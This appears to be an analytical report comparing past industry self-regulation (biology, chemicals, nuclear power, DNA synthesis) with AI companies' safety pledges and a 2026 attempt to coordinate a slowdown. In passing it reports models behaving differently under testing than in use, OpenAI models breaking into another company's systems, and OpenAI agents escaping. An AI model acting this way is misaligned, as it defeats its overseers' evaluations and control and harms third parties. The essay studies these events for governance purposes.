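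The programme may have done better on accidents, which King and Lenox did not measure. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared members' plants with similar non-member plants up to 2001 and found that members released about 16% more toxic pollution but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. An explosion wrecks a company's own factory and puts its name in the news, while a steady leak of chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. The programme could therefore reduce accidents, which companies had selfish reasons to prevent, without reducing pollution.

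In the 2000s the association, by then the American Chemistry Council, began requiring members to get certified by outside auditors. Basta, writing in the magazine Chemical Processing, called this remarkable and contrasted it with other industries, where security and environmental measures remained optional. Companies could no longer simply grade themselves. But the auditors, whom the companies pay, certify that a company has a proper system for managing safety and pollution, not that its emissions have fallen. Certification could therefore stop members from ignoring the code without making the code stricter.

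### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, soon ordered other companies to shut down reactors of the same make for changes. American electricity companies could see that another accident anywhere might close all of their plants, and by the end of the year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to regulate themselves. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this shared risk, and judged that self-regulation had been surprisingly successful.

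All of the roughly 55 companies that ran American nuclear plants joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, to spend a couple of weeks at each plant, and then grades it. The grades are confidential, but the companies' chief executives meet every year and learn how each of them has done. A chief executive with a bad grade has to face peers whose plants might be closed because of problems at his. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had closed in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty, INPO's criticism helped push out the company's leaders.

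INPO also has sanctions beyond embarrassment. King and Lenox report that it twice showed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The blogger Devanney emphasises insurance instead. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute if one of them has an accident that exceeds its own insurance, and a plant could hardly get insured without belonging to INPO. He thinks this "suicide pact" explains why the industry acted. But in 1979 each owner's contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, much less than a long shutdown would cost. Fear of the regulator probably mattered more at first, and insurance became important once Congress raised the contribution to $63 million in 1988.

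The nuclear industry did not always have reason to fear the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that the NRC had closed more than half of 62 high-priority safety issues since 1984 without requiring any change. It also quotes a commissioner who complained in 1985 that his colleagues were hostile to their own mission. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) may therefore have succeeded partly by doing work that the NRC neglected. But a regulator that trusts an industry's private inspectors may stop checking for itself.

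American reactors became more reliable. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven emergency shutdowns a year, and by the early 1990s it had fewer than two. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC also tightened many rules after 1979. Operators had a financial reason to cooperate with INPO. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so much of what INPO asked for paid for itself.

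King and Lenox suggest that INPO had an easier task because government regulation limited competition between its members. Electricity companies with a local monopoly could pass many of their safety costs on to customers, and they had no reason to hide good methods from each other. If limited competition was essential, safety should have suffered when many states opened their electricity markets in the late 1990s and about half of the country's reactors went to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman tested this in 2014 and found that safety did not get worse at those plants and some measures improved.

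Her result is good evidence against the idea that competition alone ruins safety. But the new owners still faced the NRC and INPO, so her result does not show how competition would have affected safety without them. Competition may also cause harm through rare decisions that don't show up in averages. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC had wanted an inspection weeks earlier but had let the owner wait, and its inspector general concluded that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced that decision.

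### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order have not had an accident like Three Mile Island. A customer submits a sequence online, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. In 2006 a Guardian reporter had a short piece of smallpox DNA sent to his home. The piece was harmless by itself, but the order showed that a company might not know what it was selling. A careful company therefore compares each order with the DNA of known viruses and bacteria, has an expert review any match, and checks who the customer is.

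In 2009 the industry disagreed about how thoroughly to screen orders. A group of mostly German companies had drafted a code that required a person to review every suspicious match. GeneArt, the largest producer, and the Californian company DNA2.0 proposed a cheaper system in which software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous organisms, without expert review. Such software is fast, but it misses anything not on the list.

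The stricter approach won within months. In November 2009 GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies, which claimed about 80% of the market, formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and promised human review after all. Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar at Berkeley who had worked with the German group, gives much of the credit to the large drug companies, which bought a lot of DNA, could afford to pay slightly more, and did not want a supplier that might cause a scandal. His account comes from one side of the dispute, and the US government was also drafting guidance at the time. Still, it is an example of the race to the top that Amodei wants in AI, with customers rewarding careful firms.

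This commercial reward has weakened because DNA has become much cheaper. Suppose that screening costs $10 an order. When a gene of 1,000 letters cost $500, as it did around 2009, screening took 2% of the price. At $70, it takes 14%. A company that doesn't screen can undercut its rivals by that much, and a small laboratory that pays its own bills may not care whether its supplier screens. The big drug companies may still insist on screening, but a terrorist would order from a supplier that didn't screen, if there were one.

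Even DNA companies that screen their orders can miss dangerous ones. In an FBI-approved test, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent the DNA. In October 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. They had privately told the software's makers about the problem, and the makers improved their products before the researchers published. This voluntary cooperation succeeded, though fixing software costs a company much less than turning away customers.

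The US government had meanwhile tried to use its buying power. A 2024 policy would have required researchers with federal grants to buy only from companies that screen, much as the NIH had attached conditions to its grants after Asilomar. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the policy within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a new version. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, and early in 2026 the US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a law requiring it. Some companies that already screened had asked for such a law, because it would impose the same cost on rivals that did not.

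### What the cases have in common

| | Genetic engineering, 1974–75 | Responsible Care, from 1989 | Nuclear operators, from 1979 | DNA companies, from 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | A small scientific field, with laboratories in many countries | 130 of about 1,500 companies at first | About 55, including every operator | 5 at first, with about 80% of the market |
| Shared reputation | Strong | Strong | Very strong | Moderate |
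| Outside threat | New laws and lawsuits | New environmental laws | Closure by the regulator | Regulation after a misuse |
| Sanctions | None during the pause, loss of grants afterwards | None at first, later outside auditors | Bad grades, insurance, reports to the regulator | Loss of large customers |
| Profit at stake | Small at first, large by 1977 | Large, since cutting pollution costs money | Small, since safer plants also earned more | Small at first, growing as prices fell |
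| Result | Everyone complied for seven months | No measurable cut in pollution, but apparently fewer accidents | Large improvement over decades | Most big companies screen, but others can undercut them |

A shared reputation was not enough to make an industry restrain itself. Chemical companies shared a reputation about as much as nuclear operators did. But an electricity company could be sure that a rival's nuclear accident would hurt it, while a chemical company could improve its image without polluting less. King and Lenox point out that the chemical industry was protecting its reputation rather than clean air and water. AI companies that cooperated mainly to reassure the public could likewise protect their reputation without making their technology safer.

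Group size does not explain the results either. Biologists in many countries kept their promise, while a handful of DNA companies could not stop others from selling to the customers they refused. The most durable cooperation had a credible outsider behind it. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both see what a company does and punish it. This supports Ostrom's emphasis on monitoring, but unlike her villagers, the chemical companies had little reason to watch each other closely, because their pollution harmed other people.

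The biologists kept to their pause in the summer of 1974 without an enforcer, but only for a short time, with a conference ahead and little money at stake. An AI pause would probably involve a great deal of money from the first day, which would make it more like the insulin race. It could still borrow the biologists' method of agreeing to hold off on a few clearly dangerous experiments, with a fixed date to decide what comes next.

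### The attempts that nobody remembers

These four cases could mislead, because successful attempts at self-restraint are more likely to become famous. Hurlbut writes in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that people have treated Asilomar as a "near-mythic" model for scientists who want to govern themselves. If a few engineers in another field had proposed a similar pause and their colleagues had ignored them, there would have been no conference or archive, and probably no historian would have written about it.

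The four cases can show how restraint succeeds or fails but not how often, because nobody knows how many groups have tried to restrain themselves or how many succeeded. Suppose 30 groups have tried and 6 succeeded. If historians write about all of the successes but only a quarter of the 24 failures, readers will find 6 of each and conclude that restraint works half the time, when it worked in one case out of five.

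Some failures also look like successes because nobody measures them. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a law required American factories to report their emissions, and they doubted that such a study would be possible in many other industries. Without that law, the main evidence would have been the companies' reports on themselves. Some successes may be missed too, since a scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record. But that kind of restraint needs no agreement between rivals, so it would be weak evidence about whether competing companies can keep one.

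## What AI companies promised and did, 2023 to mid-2026

Checking AI companies' safety promises means relying mostly on documents the companies wrote about themselves, because there is nothing like the chemical factories' emissions figures. These documents show fairly clearly what the companies promised and when they changed their minds, but it is much harder to learn from them how carefully the companies behaved, or why.

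### Promises to governments and the public

In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to have people try to misuse new models before release, to share information about dangers with each other and governments, and to guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The commitments were meant to last until laws covered the same subjects. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

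Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to share information about risks, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. That month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul, promising mainly to develop safety frameworks. The signatories included xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

A safety framework is a company's plan for detecting dangerous abilities in its models and responding to them. For example, if a model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company might have to block such requests and protect the model's weights more strictly. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but noted that most risk management was still voluntary. They also reported that models increasingly behave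 differently in tests than in real use. This is a serious weakness because a framework takes effect only when a test detects the danger.

### Two attempts to mark the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, took 30 specific promises from the White House commitments. They gave a company a point for each promise if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 to show it was keeping that promise. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

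The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Apple 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, but only five had published safety evaluations, which is roughly what one would expect if companies mostly disclose what helps them sell. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The average in that area was 17% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two scores for the software company Palantir is used.

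These scores measure what companies disclosed, and a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. A company that made no image or audio models also got all four points for labelling AI-made images and sound, as many as Apple earned in total. Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had refused to sign, or the same companies before they signed, so the results don't show whether the pledges changed anything. They suspect that the first companies to sign were already working in much the way the commitments described.

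For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D+ for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

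The reviewers decided for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute could not verify what the companies said about themselves. A few of the 37 indicators reflect a company's opinions more than its safety work, such as whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be controlled. The grades are therefore best read as informed opinion. Simpler facts, such as whether a company has published a framework, are easier to trust.

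| Company | White House commitments, score at end of 2024 | Signed at Seoul in May 2024 | Had published a framework by June 2026 | Safety Index score, June 2026 (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | Yes | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No | No | 0.87 |
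| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | Yes | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Yes | No | 0.33 |

Two years after signing the commitments at Seoul, Mistral and Z.ai still had not published frameworks, and they faced no penalty because the commitments were voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's members did better, but they are also the largest and richest companies, with the most staff to write reports and the most attention from governments. Membership may have helped them, or companies that already took the subject seriously may have been more likely to join.

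### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* to let the company lower its safeguards against a danger if another developer releases a model that is highly dangerous in the same way and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The company's reason was that a rival's unsafe model would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

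This argument works well for some dangers but poorly for others. Someone who is refused help with a weapon by one chatbot can ask another, so a careful company protects few people if a careless one offers the same help. But a company that loses control of its own model adds a danger that would not otherwise exist. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, which makes the chance that at least one does about 23%. If one company removes its own risk entirely, that chance falls to about 19%, even if the other four change nothing. OpenAI's framework covers both kinds of danger, because it deals with AI that improves itself as well as with weapons and hacking.

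Fortune (2025) reported that the provision had drawn criticism. One problem is that OpenAI could weaken its safeguards a great deal and still be more careful than a careless rival. If the rival blocks 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could go from blocking 95% to blocking 20% and still have the stronger safeguards. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI decides whether it has met it. If every company adopted such a provision, the least careful one could end up setting the standard for the rest, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model. The duty to announce a change still offers protection, because a company without such a rule could lower its safeguards quietly.

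Anthropic published its original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy committed the company to pausing if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote that allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the unilateral commitment to pause.

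In the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic blamed a collective action problem. If one company paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

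In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its danger thresholds had proved unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Governments had been slow to act, and a single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that the old policy implied. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that nobody can yet protect model weights from the most capable foreign spies.

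Only some of these reasons concern competition. A monopolist would also have trouble with blurred thresholds and with security that nobody knows how to provide. Anthropic could have corrected the thresholds and kept its pledge to pause even if its competitors did not, so the blurred thresholds better explain why it rewrote the policy than why it dropped the pledge.

Anthropic's new policy still includes promises to delay, but they depend on what other companies do. If Anthropic has a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is containing the risk, it promises to contain the risk as well as they do, delaying if necessary. It makes no promise to delay when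 some competitors are close and at least one may be careless.

That gap is probably wide. Suppose Anthropic has four such competitors and is 90% sure that each is careful. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are careful is only about 66%, which is hardly strong evidence. Several careful companies could each go ahead because none could be sure enough of all the others. Conditional cooperators face this difficulty when they cannot see what the others are doing, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

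### Criticism and the company's answer

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause, some citing competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

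In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited the February decision, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, so these two criticisms are not entirely independent.

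A more general objection to what Anthropic did is that a promise to pause is meant to bind a company when it will be tempted to continue. According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice until a company has a profitable model that it cannot make safe, and Anthropic reconsidered before it reached that point.

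A company that has withdrawn one pledge will also find it harder to convince others that it will keep the next. This matters a good deal if a convincing pledge can slow rivals down, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, but less if rivals often speed up instead, as in Gan's model.

Anthropic replied, in part, that it preferred to change the policy openly rather than define the later danger levels so that they were easy to meet, which it thought would betray the policy's purpose. The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review any report that covers the most capable models and leaves out important information. If the company wants to go ahead largely because rivals are already creating the danger, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve.

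In the same month as the Center for AI Safety's statement, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. At least one case clearly supports this. The Future of Life Institute, which is critical of the company's military work, reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise is much vaguer than the one the company dropped, since it includes no test and leaves the judgement to the people who would have to stop.

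### The case that competition raises standards

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls a "race to the top", one company shows that a careful practice is possible, and market forces then push others to adopt it. His main example is hiring. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

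The mechanism is plausible because a few hundred engineers can choose between the leading companies, and many of them care about safety. Unlike a pact, it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. Amodei concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, which has to speed up the whole field to stay there.

His evidence about hiring is his own recollection, without dates or numbers. The spread of safety frameworks is better documented. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its own policy on 18 December. Anthropic says that Google DeepMind also followed within months, and that some companies later adopted similar filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish frameworks, and GovAI agrees that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation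 for these laws. If so, a voluntary practice at one company helped create a legal duty for its competitors.

Three months is a short time to develop a policy, however, and OpenAI may already have been working on its own. Both companies had signed the White House commitments that July. Many of the later frameworks came after governments asked for them at Seoul or made them compulsory. OpenAI, for example, wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific legal obligations. The Future of Life Institute likewise connects the fuller frameworks of 2026 with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Competition for staff and customers probably helped the idea spread early on, but its effect is hard to separate from that of government pressure.

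Most leading companies have adopted frameworks and rewards for outsiders who report flaws, which take little time. Yet the institute found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests, and none had run controlled trials on its current flagship model to measure how much it helps people do harm. Four companies weakened or abandoned the most demanding promise, the pledge to pause. A good whistleblowing policy takes a lawyer a few weeks to write and may impress recruits, but a company that stops building the newest models may lose engineers who want to work on them.

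Competition might therefore raise standards only until they delay a product. A practice that slowed companies down but spread before any government required it would be evidence against this view. Evidence against any race to the top would be that careful companies had no advantage in hiring or sales, or that rivals copied them as readily when they lowered their standards as when they raised them.

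There are some signs of the latter. OpenAI adopted its provision about competitors six months after Anthropic added its footnote, though the timing alone does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed their bans on military use of their models. Eight companies appeared in both of the last two editions of the Safety Index. Four of them had lower grades in the summer of 2026 than in the winter before, and only Meta had a higher one. But the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military work between the two editions, which probably lowered some of the grades.

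Companies have also tightened their rules for reasons largely unrelated to their rivals. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and applying tougher safeguards after its models broke into another company's systems and approached a critical threshold for hacking.

### Stated reasons and real causes

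Outside experts also rate competition as a serious danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race and release unsafe systems, tied for the most severe risk, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took new precautions.

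A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, but also a loss of more than $100 billion, a much less severe outcome. The risks overlap, since an unsafe system released in a race would probably do its damage through a cyberattack or a weapon, which the experts rated separately. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Competition was not among the five risks that the experts still put above 10% even if companies and governments took practical precautions. The experts seem to have thought the race was dangerous but manageable.

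Neither these judgements nor the companies' documents can prove that competition caused the retreat from earlier promises. Companies have reason to blame competition whether or not it was the cause, because "our rivals left us no choice" is more flattering than "it would have cost too much". Executives may sincerely believe this explanation when it is only part of the truth. Other changes between 2023 and 2026 could have contributed alongside competition, as the models became more powerful, the US government turned against regulation, and the companies learned that their tests were unreliable. There are also no frontier developers without competitors to compare them with.

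In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw on other industries to argue that organisations under pressure drift towards disaster without anyone deciding to be reckless. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers knew that the seals in its booster rockets were wearing away. But each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve, until the people who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern at AI companies, which write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed.

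The paper's three cases are all famous disasters, so they cannot show how often such drift ends badly. They do suggest, though the paper does not discuss this, that drift can happen without competition. Boeing was racing Airbus when it designed the 737 MAX, whose faulty software caused two crashes. But the shuttle belonged to NASA, a government agency that had no shareholders and was under pressure from its own delayed schedule. An AI developer without competitors might therefore drift too, if it had promised results to a government or the public. Anthropic's conduct does not fit the pattern neatly, because when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

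Anthropic's explanation can be tested. If fear of careless rivals was the main obstacle, companies should welcome strict rules that bind all of them, because such rules would remove the disadvantage of being careful. If cost was the main obstacle, they should resist even those rules. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind take positions on legislation that do not match their stated commitments to safety. A company may honestly oppose a particular law, for example because it is badly drafted or would not bind developers in other countries. But a company that blames its rivals for its own lack of restraint, and then opposes rules that would also restrain those rivals, probably has concerns besides competition.

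## The attempt to slow AI development together, July to December 2026

Before the summer of 2026, AI companies had mostly made safety promises individually or at a government's request. Between July and December, the leading rivals said publicly that they should all slow down. Meanwhile, they kept releasing new models, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

The 1,224 employees who signed a statement in July wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole industry, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask any company to slow down. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi, but this committed them to nothing because the request was to the government. Axios quotes a blunter signer, the OpenAI employee Leo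 Gao, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and thought people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. The warnings carried more weight after OpenAI's agents escaped that month.

The Trump administration had already shown that a government could hold models back. Fortune reported that over the previous two months, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials had published few rules for these decisions, so companies could not easily predict the next one.

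In August OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July break-in and the hacking ability of the company's next model, Astra. The pause did not keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI released it at the start of September, though better safeguards may have justified the release.

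### Nine hours on 12 September

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's rivals backed him within hours of his publishing *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. in New York. At 11 a.m. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, posted "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

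Amodei had proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, to check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. That was still a sensible place to start, because conditional cooperators cannot respond to each other's restraint unless they can see it.

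Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that if democratic countries slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and in November he put that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. An agreement among American companies could therefore provide at most about a year. A longer slowdown would need China's cooperation or a longer lead, which is one reason he also wanted tight controls on exports to China.

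Huamani and Chan report that, of the possible agreements with China, Amodei thought a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He expected joint testing of models before release to be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human help, to be harder still. He compared the speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

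Altman gave a fuller answer two days later. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an argument that a training run is safe, before any major reinforcement learning run, and he hoped that other companies would do something similar. He saw no need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged the companies to slow down without the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that they had only wanted to shape regulation in their own favour.

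Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a HOAX". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a different objection from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, which compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei had also written that he wanted to slow China's progress, so Chinese companies had little to gain by joining on his terms. In the same month, however, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

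### What antitrust law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal per se, without asking whether they did any good. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If it did, the companies probably couldn't defend the agreement on safety grounds.

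Safety arguments have failed as a defense under antitrust law before. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight cite, an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. It relied on the idea that competition gives buyers better products. That reasoning is less convincing when the harm falls on people who bought nothing, but unsafe buildings can also injure passers-by, and the Court made no exception for that.

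The legality of an agreement between AI companies depends heavily on its form. If four companies agree that none of them will train a model above a certain size before July, the agreement looks like a limit on output. Holland & Knight's reasoning suggests that a court would look much more favorably on companies that design a test for hacking ability together, share the results, and each decide what to do with a model that fails. However, this second arrangement leaves every company free to carry on, so a careful one can still lose ground to the others. A joint limit on training would relieve that competitive pressure, but it is also the agreement most likely to be illegal.

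The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research by the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government pay only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if they lose a private lawsuit. But the act generally does not protect agreements that restrict each partner's own research, as pacing would. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, which enforce US antitrust law, said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing warnings, but one that doesn't necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

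A company can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether the department would sue. Stanley Woodward, who leads the department's antitrust work, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. But the department's answer would not bind private plaintiffs. Only a waiver authorized by an act of Congress could stop customers from suing.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", and said officials would not need to take part in them. Several people who had enforced antitrust law thought this unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Department of Justice, said legitimate collaboration on safety was already legal. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk, according to *US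 FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Amodei and his critics were partly talking about different things. Kanter is probably right that companies can legally work together on testing and warnings, but Amodei had good reason to worry that the law might not allow them to agree on limits to the speed of development.

Lawfare has proposed that the antitrust agencies reassure companies that want to cooperate lawfully by publishing guidance confirming that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would help with joint testing but not with a pause. A later Lawfare article calls a coordinated pause the hardest case and quotes a leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. An antitrust lawyer might see this statement, which economists would call conditional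 cooperation, as an offer to competitors.

Officials grew less sympathetic as the companies asked for more. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulations and an antitrust exemption.

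### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers who sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They claim that the companies' coordination began with the July statement and that the companies reached most of their agreement on 12 September. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. This is an odd argument to make alongside their lawyer's warning that AI "could kill us all", but private antitrust plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property, and fear of a disaster would not be enough.

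The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down, but they object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They call Amodei's plan a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

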